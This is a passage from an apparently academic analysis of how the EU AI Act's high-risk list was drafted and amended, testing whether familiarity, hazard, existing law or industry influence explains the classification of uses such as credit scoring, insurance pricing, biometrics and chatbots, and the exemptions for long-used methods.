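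Rough measures do more than blur the result. Suppose that hazard alone decides how strictly lawmakers treat an application. Let *r* be the correlation between familiarity and true hazard, and let *q* be the share of the variation in the researchers' hazard scores that is real and not noise. In a linear regression on familiarity and the noisy scores, with strictness and familiarity measured in standard deviations, familiarity would get a coefficient of

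*r*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* × *r*²).

If *r* is −0.5 and *q* is 0.5, the coefficient is about −0.29. Familiar applications would seem to get lenient treatment because they are familiar, even though familiarity had no effect.

Viscusi's finding is fairly safe from this error. Synthetic chemicals were about as likely as natural ones to cause cancer and, if anything, less potent, so noise in the potency measure could not easily have made them look over-regulated. A test on AI applications would be more exposed to the error. People tend to keep using software that does them little obvious harm, which probably makes *r* negative. A poor hazard scale would then make the results appear to support the familiarity explanation even if it were false.

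## How the EU's high-risk list was drafted and changed

The AI Act's high-risk list is poorly suited to such statistical tests, but documents record how it was drafted and changed. Between February 2020 and July 2026, the EU institutions produced a White Paper, a consultation, an impact assessment, a proposal, two competing sets of changes, a law and an amendment to that law. Political scientists use the term process tracing for putting such documents in order and checking them for the evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true.

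If an application was left off the list because existing law covered it, officials should have named that law, and it should have been in force or in preparation at the time. If industry resistance kept the application off, the industry should have asked for the change before it was made. If lawmakers copied an earlier model, they should have cited it or used similar wording. If they made a judgement about hazard, they should have described the harm and preferably given some evidence. Familiarity would leave very little evidence, since officials are unlikely to write that a system seems safe because everyone is used to it. The documents can therefore count against the familiarity explanation more easily than they can confirm it, for example by showing that lawmakers treated an old application strictly or argued about it before leaving it off the list.

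### The White Paper and the consultation

In its White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission proposed classifying an AI application as high-risk only if it met two tests. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use had to be risky too. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment scheduling system, which would fail the second test because a flaw in it would "normally" not pose a significant risk.

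This example is about the closest the record comes to supporting the familiarity explanation. Scheduling software is ordinary office equipment, and the Commission offered no evidence that its failures are harmless. A lost appointment could delay a cancer diagnosis, but most lost appointments do little damage, so the low-hazard explanation fits the example just as well.

Two uses were to count as high-risk in any sector. One was remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The other was recruitment, together with other uses that affect workers' rights. The Commission justified including recruitment by citing its importance to individuals and the body of EU law on equality at work. Existing law was thus a reason to place recruitment in a higher tier, although under the coverage explanation existing law should lower tiers. The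 two effects are compatible because a law that gives people a right without requiring checks on the software can make the software seem more dangerous, while a law that already requires similar checks makes new ones seem redundant.

The White Paper had already proposed limiting mandatory rules to high-risk systems when more than 1,250 stakeholders commented on it, so the limit can't have come from their responses. Among industry and business responses, 55% supported the limit, compared with 39% of citizens' responses, though people who answer a consultation are not a random sample of the public. The Commission's eventual proposal kept the limit, which was closer to what business wanted.

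### How the Commission found its candidates

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) abandoned the sector test on the grounds that an application can be low-risk in a high-risk sector, such as document management in the courts, or high-risk in a low-risk sector. The Commission looked at individual uses instead, starting from 132 examples in a draft report by two international standards bodies. It added uses that the European Parliament had called high-risk in 2020, suggestions from the consultation and examples from other sources.

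The starting pool matters because an application outside it could reach the list only if somebody else raised it. The published version of the standards report, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2021), includes credit scoring, fraud detection, a virtual bank assistant and a product called "Loan in 7 minutes", so old purposes were clearly not excluded. However, people who contribute examples to a report on AI would probably rather describe a new project than software that has run unnoticed since the 1990s. Leaving out such software would be the same kind of omission that misled the mechanics who saw an incomplete diagram of car faults.

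The drafters then applied ten criteria to each use:

- how widely people use the system or are about to use it;
- whether it has caused harm or given rise to significant concerns about harm;
- how severe the harm would be;
- how many people it could affect;
- whether it could cause more than one kind of harm;
- how far people depend on the result, including whether they can opt out;
- how vulnerable they are in relation to the system's user;
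- whether the result is reversible;
- whether legal remedies exist and work;
- how far existing EU law already prevents the risk.

The first criterion contradicts the familiarity explanation, since wide use makes a system more likely to be classified as high-risk. The second could let perceived risk affect the classification, because "significant concerns" can count even where no harm has occurred, and people tend to raise concerns about new things. The last criterion makes the coverage explanation part of the method. No criterion refers to an application's age or to the cost for the industry that sells it.

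Applying these criteria depends on evidence about each use, and the Commission conceded that robust and representative evidence of harm was scarce, because nobody had the data or any mechanism for monitoring AI. Individual legal challenges were increasing, and for the ban on social scoring the drafters could cite two systems that public authorities had used, one in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe and the Dutch system SyRI. But for the list as a whole they relied heavily on judgement. The official account, in which lawmakers measured hazard and sorted uses accordingly, therefore describes their method more accurately than the data they had. Without data, impressions, including familiarity, can influence judgements more easily.

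The Commission also explained why it left out some of the uses Parliament wanted:

| Use that Parliament called high-risk | Reason for leaving it off the list |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | An EU regulation of 2017 already covers it extensively |
| Elections and political campaigns | Proposed laws on digital services and electronic privacy would cover them |
| Brokering, taxation, emission controls | Existing law suffices, and evidence of harm from AI is insufficient |
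| Autonomous military systems | Outside the scope of the law |

Most of these uses were left off the list because other laws already covered them. Insufficient evidence is a less convincing reason, because other uses were listed despite scarce evidence. An official who finds tax software dull and software that grades pupils alarming could require stronger evidence of risk for the tax software without noticing. The documents don't show that this happened, though such a bias would not appear in them.

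The Commission also considered setting only general criteria and letting each provider assess its own system. It acknowledged that this might catch dangerous uses the Commission had missed, but rejected the idea because companies would face more uncertainty and higher costs. It chose a closed list instead, knowing that the list might have gaps, and asked for the power to fill them later.

### Six applications in four texts

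The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its own version in December 2022, and Parliament adopted another in June 2023. Negotiators from all three institutions then agreed on the final text in closed meetings. Biometric verification and remote identification appear together below because lawmakers defined each partly by contrast with the other.

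| Application | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems of very large platforms | Not listed | Not listed | High-risk on social media | Not listed |
| Credit scoring | High-risk, except small providers' own systems | High-risk, except small firms' own systems | High-risk, except fraud detection | High-risk, except fraud detection |
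| Insurance | Not listed | High-risk for risk assessment and pricing of life and health cover | High-risk for decisions on eligibility for life and health cover | High-risk for risk assessment and pricing of life and health cover |
| Biometric verification | Not listed | Not listed | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |
| Remote biometric identification | High-risk; live police use in public mostly banned | High-risk; live police use in public mostly banned | Live use in public banned; most other uses high-risk | High-risk; live police use in public mostly banned |
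| Emotion recognition | Transparency duty; high-risk for police and border control | Transparency duty; high-risk for police and border control | Banned for police, border control, work and education; otherwise high-risk | Banned at work and in education, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk |
| General chatbots | Transparency duty | Transparency duty | Transparency duty, plus rules for the underlying models | Transparency duty, plus rules for the underlying models |

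### Recommender systems

The Commission left online platforms mostly to the Digital Services Act because it had already proposed that law in December 2020, four months before the AI Act. According to the Commission's impact assessment, officials considered banning further AI practices that manipulate people but dropped the idea because the Digital Services Act targeted those problems and data protection and consumer law already dealt with many of them.

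In 2023 Parliament added to the high-risk list the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to suggest other users' posts. The Digital Services Act was already in force, but Parliament evidently thought the AI Act's duties were still needed. It argued that meeting the AI Act's technical requirements would make it easier for platforms to manage their risks under the Digital Services Act.

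Negotiators removed the entry during closed negotiations. The final law's recitals, the explanations that precede its articles, refer to the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules for AI embedded in very large platforms, but give no reason for the removal. The record best supports the explanation that existing law already covered these systems. However, this explains lighter duties better than it explains having none, because the high-risk tier would have added specific requirements to the platforms' general duty to manage risks under that Act.

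Familiarity is a less plausible explanation for the omission of recommenders from the final list. They were old and extremely common, yet Parliament put them on its list, so their later omission was not an oversight. The incumbent platforms may have influenced the decision, since they are rich and well organised, and their influence would be hardest to see in a private negotiation. Parliament's entry was also narrow, and the recommenders of online shops and music services never appeared in any of the four texts. It is unclear from the documents whether the drafters judged these harmless or did not think of them.

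### Credit scoring and its exception

The White Paper did not name finance among its risky sectors, although it mentioned a refused credit card as a decision that should be open to human review afterwards. Parliament included the granting of loans among its high-risk uses in 2020, and the Commission put credit scoring on the list in 2021, where it stayed in every later version. According to Recital 58 of the final law, credit scoring is listed because a score determines a person's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity, and because scoring can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

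This is strong evidence for the low-hazard explanation, in the sense that lawmakers looked for serious harm, and strong evidence against the familiarity explanation. Existing law can't explain why lending is on the list either. Lending and algorithmic trading were both heavily regulated, but the Commission accepted existing rules as a reason to leave out only trading. A likely reason for the difference is that an unfair loan refusal hurts an identifiable person, while a faulty trading program mainly endangers investors and markets.

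The Commission originally proposed exempting small providers that built a credit-scoring system for their own use. Parliament replaced that exception with one for systems that detect financial fraud, and the final law kept Parliament's version. According to the recital, systems that EU law provides for to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk, and neither should those that calculate how much capital banks and insurers must hold.

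Familiarity could explain the exception for fraud detection, since banks have long used statistics to spot suspicious payments. But the stated reason refers to other EU law, which supports the explanation that existing law already covers these systems. Fraud detection also has an obvious benefit to customers, which tends to make a risk look smaller, and it has industry backing. The record doesn't rule out these other explanations. The risk of a wrongly frozen account did not outweigh the considerations in favor of the exception.

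Industry has continued to argue that existing law already covers the systems in the main entry. EMA (2025), a trade association for electronic-money firms, told the Commission that data protection law already provided safeguards for systems that assess creditworthiness, and asked it to clarify how that law fits together with the AI Act. The entry has so far stayed on the list despite such arguments.

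### Insurance pricing

The Commission's proposal did not include insurance, although Parliament had named it as a risky sector in 2020. Governments raised it instead. By October 2021, 17 of them had sent written comments on the proposal and its annexes, and the Council of the EU later released part of the compiled comments. A month after the deadline for comments, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021) added digital infrastructure and insurance to the list. The insurance entry covered setting premiums, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and assessing claims.

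By December 2022 the Council had narrowed the insurance entry to risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Parliament's version covered decisions on who is eligible for those two kinds of insurance, but the final law follows the Council's. The reasons given in the law's recital are the effect on people's livelihoods and the danger of financial exclusion and discrimination.

Lawmakers added life insurance pricing to the high-risk list during the negotiations, although it is one of the oldest statistical applications there. Insurers were already calculating life premiums from mortality tables in the eighteenth century. The familiarity explanation predicts that lawmakers would have left it off, so its addition again supports the explanation based on hazard.

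Familiarity can't explain why lawmakers kept life insurance on the list but left out motor insurance when they narrowed the insurance entry. Both are old, familiar products, and in many countries drivers must buy motor insurance. Lawmakers may have considered a refusal of health cover worse than an expensive car policy, or insurers may have persuaded governments to limit the entry. The reasons for the change are not in the published texts. In 2025 several stakeholders asked for motor, home, disability and professional liability insurance to be added, and the Commission promised to monitor the area and collect evidence of actual harm.

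### Faces: verification and identification

Biometric verification checks whether one person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face. Remote identification compares the faces of many people with a database. The European Commission had already distinguished the two in a footnote to the White Paper, and every later text kept verification out of the high-risk tier. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines verification as a one-to-one comparison and remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement.

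The stated reason for leaving biometric verification off the high-risk list is that it has only a minor effect on fundamental rights compared with biometric identification. Of the six cases, this one looks at first like the best evidence that familiarity mattered, because the two techniques are closely related and hundreds of millions of people use verification every day to unlock their phones. But arithmetic supports the stated reason. Suppose a face-matching program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A stranger who picks up a phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. A camera that compares 50,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people makes 50 million comparisons, and would wrongly flag about 50 passers-by.

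Remote identification is also involuntary and hard to avoid, two traits that psychologists associate with dread. Dread may have strengthened the case for strict rules, but remote identification is more hazardous than verification regardless. Verification can still cause harm, since a person whose face the software fails to recognise could lose access to a bank account or a public benefit. Lawmakers could have judged that harm too leniently because they unlock their own phones this way, but the record contains no sign that they did, and it supports low hazard as the reason for verification's classification.

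### Emotion recognition

In 2021 the Commission proposed only that people be told when an emotion recognition system was analysing them, except in policing and border control, where it classed the use as high-risk. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban with narrow exceptions, such as for health. Parliament wanted to ban it in four settings, including policing and border control. The final law bans it at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses, and makes nearly all other uses high-risk, including those by police and border authorities.

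Emotion recognition moved to a higher risk tier even as the technology became better known, which does not fit the idea that familiarity makes people more lenient. The final law's recitals express serious doubts about whether software can infer emotions, since people show emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also cite the imbalance of power at work and in education. These are arguments about hazard, and the sequence of events shows who argued for stricter rules before they were adopted. The concession to police and border forces looks more like a result of political weight, because the governments that run them sit in the Council.

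The same part of the list has included lie detectors for police and border authorities since the first proposal, although police have used polygraphs for about a century. By contrast, the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, so software that infers a customer's mood from the wording of an email is not covered. Companies had analysed the sentiment of texts for years before the Act. That familiarity might explain the exclusion, but the reason might also be that people can choose their words more easily than their facial expressions.

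### General chatbots

Chatbots have had a transparency duty in every version. In the White Paper, the Commission wanted people to know when they were dealing with a machine, unless it was obvious. It noted that data protection law already contained some such rules. At the time, chatbots usually answered simple questions about bills or parcels.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations. Because it was new, poorly understood and constantly in the news, the familiarity explanation predicts that lawmakers would have moved it to a higher tier than an equally harmful old application. Some tried to, and one proposed amendment would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. In June 2023, *Time* magazine reported, citing documents obtained from the Commission, that OpenAI had argued against this amendment in a paper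 it sent to officials in September 2022, and had said that its earlier model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Parliament's text did not include the amendment.

OpenAI made its request before the change and got what it wanted, as the incumbency explanation requires, but this doesn't prove that the request mattered. Lawmakers also had a technical reason to leave general chatbots off the high-risk list, because the list classifies systems by purpose and a general chatbot has no single purpose.

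Newness did affect the rules outside the tiers. Parliament and then the final law added separate duties for the general-purpose models behind such chatbots, and those duties are hard to imagine without ChatGPT. For the tier itself, however, the record points to the industry's political influence and the persistence of a duty designed for much simpler software. The industry was young, which suggests that money and organisation can protect a product before it becomes familiar.

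### Who else asked for what

Before the European Commission made its proposal, European Digital Rights and more than 60 other non-governmental organisations wrote an open letter asking for bans on predictive policing and on AI in border control, decisions about social benefits, and individual risk assessments in criminal law. The Commission refused most of these bans, arguing that the uses could be beneficial with proper safeguards, and classified many of the uses as high risk instead. Without this pressure, some of these entries might have been weaker, so organised interests can raise an application's risk tier as well as lower it.

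The best figures on who takes part come from a consultation held in June and July 2025, after the Act had entered into force. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list, counts 547 responses. Companies and associations sent 243 (44%), compared with 56 from civil society and five from consumer organisations. Around 20% of respondents suggested additions or questioned whether the list needed new areas, and most did not support removing any entry. The other 80% is a poor measure of agreement because the Commission also counted blank answers as satisfaction with the list.

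An imbalance in numbers does not show who succeeded. To support the incumbency explanation, a researcher would need a request, a later change that matches it, and some reason to think that officials would not have made the change anyway. The public record often contains the first two but rarely the third, because the decisive meetings were private.

### The first review of the list

In the review, the European Commission also answers the familiarity explanation. It writes that the threshold for changing the list is "not merely technological novelty or public concern" but a demonstrable risk comparable to those already on it. This shows which reason officials consider legitimate, but it can't show what makes them see a risk as comparable.

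Comparing new uses with those already listed also makes early choices last. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of the list's eight areas and is at least as risky as a use already there. If the original drafters overlooked a whole area of ordinary software, the Commission cannot add that area by itself, however harmful the software turns out to be. It does not have to review the areas until August 2028. This is path dependence in Pierson's sense, and an oversight caused by familiarity would persist just as a sound judgement would.

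The review led to no additions to the list. Many governments thought it was too early to add any because the high-risk duties had not started. One government suggested listing AI that helps decide who gets a driving licence, a firearms licence or a permit to handle explosives, but the Commission rejected this because it found little evidence that such uses were high-risk. Two months later, the recitals of the amending regulation gave biased scoring tools for permits and licences as an example of AI that can restrict rights or keep certain groups from public services, but lawmakers did not add these tools to the list. Issuing licences is a routine government task, so the omission fits the familiarity explanation, although recognising that a harm is possible does not show how often it occurs.

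Chatbots that offer emotional support were more contested. One government and several stakeholders wanted stricter rules for them. The Commission replied that some already fall under medical device law, that the most manipulative might be illegal, and that transparency duties and the Digital Services Act provide further protection. It will monitor the rest. Although these chatbots are new and people worry about them, their classification did not change, mostly because other rules already covered them.

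For evidence of harm, the Commission used a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database held 3,791 reports from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly from the media. This is better than the scarce evidence of 2021, but journalists prefer new stories and rarely report familiar harms such as unfair credit decisions. A list revised using press reports could therefore favour new applications even if officials had no such preference.

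### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The Official Journal of the European Union published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. Its best-known effect was to delay the high-risk duties:

| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
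| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers delayed the start because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission had originally wanted the start date to depend on when it found that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline. The final text sets fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Providers of generative AI that was on the market before 2 August 2026 also got four more months, until 2 December, to mark its output as artificial.

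The delay does not move any application to another tier, and the 47 recitals mention no change to the list itself, so the six applications remain where the 2024 law put them. Because the delay applies equally to old and new uses on the list, from credit scoring to the newest tools for monitoring workers, it is not evidence of whether familiarity affects classification.

### What it changed

The amendment changed classification in the product-safety route by redefining "safety component". According to the recitals, the old definition risked covering more systems than the risk-based approach justified. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude functions that solely assist users, optimise performance or add convenience. But as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows, the definition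 still includes any component whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift would therefore no longer qualify on the basis of its purpose, but could still qualify if its failure might injure someone.

Machinery moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where products are governed mostly by their own sector's law. The reasons given are overlapping rules and the specific nature of the sector. The move is supposed to put the duties in a different law while keeping them just as strict, but some of the rules still have to be written. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

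Machine builders are also an old and well-organised industry. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), disagreement over Annex I delayed the deal that negotiators had expected in late April. The dispute shows that some parties cared how products were classified, which is at least compatible with the explanation that established industries influenced the classification. Familiarity adds little to this explanation, because people could prefer one regulator to two without believing that industrial machines are safe.

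The amendment's other change was to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which puts these systems in the highest risk tier. The bans include general systems whose providers fail to take reasonable measures against such output, and they apply from 2 December 2026. The Commission's review had found that the existing bans did not cover these systems, and the recitals describe an urgent need created by the spread of "nudification" apps.

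Several stakeholders raised addictive design in the same consultation. The European Commission called it an important area of concern but decided only to monitor it. A new technology that caused a visible scandal was banned within about two years, while features that people have scrolled through for more than a decade were not. The psychologists' work on accidents would predict this, since it found that people treat a new kind of harm as a warning but not another instance of an old one. However, sexual abuse images are a graver and much clearer wrong than an endless feed, and the Commission could name a law that already dealt with addictive design but nothing in the AI Act that stopped the apps. These two reasons are enough to explain the difference, though familiarity may also have contributed.

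## Exemptions in EU rules for long-used methods, products and systems

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give long use as a sign that a system falls outside the Act's definition of AI (paragraph 42). A program outside that definition falls under none of the Act's tiers, including the bans. The guidelines come closer to treating familiarity as a reason for lighter regulation than the drafting record does, where officials never wrote that an application deserved a lower tier because people had used it for a long time.

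### What the guidelines exclude

Under the Act, a system counts as AI only if it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 adds that this ability goes beyond "basic data processing" because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling.

In paragraph 42 the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate well-established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission writes that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. One indication of this "could be that it has been used in consolidated manner for many years", where "consolidated" presumably means "established".

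The examples that follow have little to do with hiring or lending. One uses machine learning to speed up cloud simulation in weather forecasts, and another predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth. Paragraph 45 contrasts adjustments that make a calculation run better with adjustments to a system's "decision making models".

Paragraphs 49 to 51 exclude simple prediction systems. The Commission does not count a system as AI if a basic statistical rule could perform as well, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Examples include predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and estimating how long a customer will wait for support.

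Neither exclusion covers AI-enabled spam filters. Paragraph 33 uses them to illustrate supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, here as "spam" or "not spam". Such a filter is therefore an AI system in the minimal tier. A filter that only applies a word list written by a person would probably be outside the Act.

The Commission applies the idea of long use inconsistently. It counts decades-old expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI but excludes chess programs that search through possible moves using fixed rules. A long history is evidently not enough to exempt a technique from the law.

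### Should length of use matter?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, objected the day after the Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls the reasoning "bizarre" and argues that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant. It also points out that paragraph 42 contradicts Recital 12. Under the recital, a system that can infer does more than basic data processing, but the paragraph describes models that infer without going beyond it. The Commission kept the sentence about long use when it formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025.

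The objection is strong because the definition concerns how a program produces its outputs, which long use does not change. Logistic regression learns its weights from data in the same way today as it did fifty years ago.

The best defence of exempting long-used methods starts with Recital 12, which requires a boundary between AI and "simpler traditional software", though no technical feature separates the two cleanly. The Commission treats long use only as an indication, to weigh alongside a system's design. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, also suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. The recitals of the 2026 amendment list the risks that the high-risk rules address, including unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, lack of transparency and bias. Statisticians know well how logistic regression fails, and anyone can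 read its weights, so an old method may pose less risk on the first three counts.

A formula fitted to decades of discriminatory lending will reproduce the discrimination, however well statisticians understand the formula. The defence that long-used methods are well understood is therefore convincing for cloud simulations but weak for decisions about people.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the Commission promises to update them as new questions arise. They may still influence regulators. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects national authorities to follow the Commission's separate, also non-binding guidelines on high-risk classification. But a company that relied on paragraph 42 of the definition guidelines and lost in court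 could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Paragraph 42 is the clearest evidence in the EU texts that officials treat long use as a reason for lighter rules, but it only partly supports the familiarity explanation. The Commission wrote it after Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act, so it can't show why lawmakers chose the tiers. The Commission also infers from long use that a system is simple, whereas the familiarity explanation requires people to infer that it is safe.

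### How the definition narrowed

The Commission's 2021 proposal would clearly have counted regression as AI, because its annex of AI techniques included statistical approaches and optimisation methods as well as machine learning. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) traces how the definition changed after that. Critics complained that the annex would cover a great deal of conventional software. The Council's version of December 2022 replaced the annex with descriptions of AI techniques in two recitals, one of which still named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The final law has a technology-neutral definition close to that of the OECD. Its Recital 12 mentions machine learning and approaches based on logic or encoded knowledge, but not statistical methods as a separate group.

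The Commission then consulted the public on how to interpret the definition. Industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression was AI. Poretschkin and Naeven cite a 2024 response from the Association of Consumer Credit Information Suppliers, whose members have an interest in the answer. A few months later, the Commission mentioned regression in paragraph 42 of its guidelines.

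The incumbency explanation has some support here, since an established industry made a request that the later text at least partly matches. But there is no proof that officials would have written something different without that request. Legal scholars, who did not sell credit scores, had also criticised the 2021 definition as too broad. Familiarity could explain the removal of statistical methods, but it explains less well the decision to keep logic-based systems, which are also old.

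### A scorecard and a neural network

Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, and many lenders still do it with logistic regression. The method estimates the probability that a borrower will default as

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)),

where each *x* is a fact about the borrower and the lender fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to past loans. Lenders usually convert the result into a scorecard, a table of points.

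Poretschkin and Naeven built such scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. In one of them, a person with no recent payments 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, while a person with two or more loses 29. A monthly income of at least 10,000 adds 5 points, and one of 3,000 or less subtracts 3. Every additional 20 points doubles the estimated odds of repayment. The best and worst answers to these two questions are 45 points apart, so an applicant with the best answers has estimated odds 2^(45/20), or nearly five, times those of an otherwise identical applicant with the worst.

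Suppose another lender trains a neural network on the same records, and the network approves and rejects exactly the same applicants. The network is clearly an AI system, and its purpose makes it high-risk. Whether the scorecard is also an AI system depends on how a court reads paragraph 42.

On the broadest reading, regression itself is outside the definition of an AI system. Data Protection Report suggested this could exclude many consumer credit and insurance systems from the high-risk rules. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a paper on public lists of government algorithms, also interprets the guidelines as classifying linear and logistic regression as non-AI.

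ICCL reads the paragraph much more narrowly. It argues that the Commission mentions regression only in the context of improving optimisation, and that a model used to make decisions about people remains covered by the law.

The analysis by Poretschkin and Naeven suggests an intermediate reading, which depends on how much of the model comes from data. They distinguish five levels:

- Level 0: people specify the whole calculation.
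- Level 1: people choose the formula, and data determine only the numbers in it.
- Level 2: data also select among options that people have set out, such as which variables to include.
- Level 3: data build the structure, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree.
- Level 4: data also determine how the model represents its inputs, as in a neural network.

The scheme was tested on two scorecards that both end in logistic regression. In the first, the income bands and variables were chosen by hand, which puts it at Level 1. In the second, a decision tree set the bands and an automated procedure picked the variables, which puts it at Level 3. The two were almost equally accurate. The manual scorecard had an 85.0% chance of ranking a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, and the automated one had an 85.2% chance. If paragraph 42 excludes Level 1 but not Level 3, the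 law would cover only the automated scorecard.

| Reading of paragraph 42 | Manual scorecard | Automated scorecard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression is not AI | Outside the Act | Outside the Act | High-risk |
| Only tools for improving optimisation are excluded | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Models are excluded if data only set the numbers in a fixed formula | Outside the Act | High-risk | High-risk |

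Oddly, under the third reading, the automated scorecard stays at Level 3 if an expert merges two of its income bands, but if the expert replaces all the automated choices with new ones, it falls to Level 1 and may no longer be covered by the law. Poretschkin and Naeven do not claim to know where the threshold lies. They note that fitting the weights could already count as inference, in which case even the manual scorecard would be AI.

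ICCL's reading is the most convincing of the three. It fits the Commission's own examples and keeps many of the systems that lenders use within the credit-scoring entry. The sentence about long use is also a problem for the other readings, because it does not specify whether the method, the individual system or the whole application must be old. If an old application were enough, lenders could argue that credit scoring as a whole was not AI, which lawmakers clearly did not intend.

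If logistic regression counts as a "basic statistical learning rule", a literal reading of paragraph 49 would also put the network outside the Act, because the network performs no better than the scorecard. The Commission probably did not mean this, since its examples are mostly simple averages.

A lender's duties depend on which reading applies. From December 2027, a lender that builds a high-risk system for its own use must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, document the design, arrange human oversight and register the system. From the same date, it must also assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. A lender whose scorecard is outside the definition has none of these duties. They also usually do not apply to models that calculate how much capital a bank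 must hold, unless the bank also uses those models to score applicants, according to DLA Piper (2026) on the Commission's draft guidance.

By assumption, the two lenders make identical decisions, including any unfair refusals. Data protection and lending law apply to both, so existing law can't justify treating them differently. Low hazard can justify some of the difference, because a lender using a scorecard can tell a rejected applicant exactly which answers lowered the score, while the reasons for a network's decision are harder to extract. But it can't justify checking only one model's data for bias. If courts adopted the broad reading, the scorecard's advantage would come largely from the familiarity of its technique or the influence of the industry that uses it.

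### Systems already on the market

Even if courts reject the broad reading, many existing scorecards may avoid the high-risk duties. In a footnote to the sentence on long use, the Commission cites Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published that May, still give this date. Two months later, the amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union moved the cut-off to the date on which the high-risk duties start, which is now 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

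Under the amendment's recitals, a provider that lawfully puts one unit on the market before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption has no end date for private users, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The bans apply to both old and new systems.

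Suppose two firms sell identical new tools for monitoring workers, one launched on 1 December 2027 and the other on 3 December. Only the second firm has to meet the high-risk duties, although the tools are equally hazardous and equally unfamiliar. Article 111(2) therefore favours products already on the market, even if they have been there for only a day. Lawmakers explained the clause by the need to give providers enough time and legal clarity. This justifies a transition period, but it is a poor reason for an exemption that may never end. The 2030 deadline also suggests that lawmakers did not consider older systems harmless.

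Like American rules that exempted old power stations and chemicals, the exemption may discourage improvement. A lender that redesigns its scorecard to remove bias could become subject to every high-risk duty, while a competitor that leaves a similar bias in place stays exempt. Anti-discrimination laws would still apply to both.

Providers of generative AI were treated much less generously, getting only four extra months to start marking the output of systems already on sale. Familiarity might explain the difference, since most generative systems are newer than most scoring systems. A simpler explanation is that marking output is a single task, whereas making an old high-risk system comply could mean rebuilding it.

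### Narrow and preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list can leave that tier if it plays only a limited part in a decision. Besides narrow procedural tasks and preparation for an assessment, the exceptions cover improving work a person has finished and detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided the software does not replace human judgement. The Act's recitals give examples such as finding duplicate applications, polishing a document's language, checking whether a teacher has marked inconsistently and translating files. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the underlying idea that a system may pose no significant risk if it does not "materially influence the outcome".

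Of the age-related rules, this exception is the one most plausibly based on low hazard, though strictly speaking it doesn't depend on a system's age. A language model released last week could qualify if it only translates loan applications, but a thirty-year-old scoring formula normally could not, because automatically evaluating people's finances is profiling, which rules out the exception.

Familiarity could still affect how companies use the exception, because providers first judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Removing duplicates is such an ordinary office task that a provider may not think hard about the consequences of an error. If the software mistakes two applicants for the same person and deletes one application, that applicant loses the chance of the job, just as they would with a low score.

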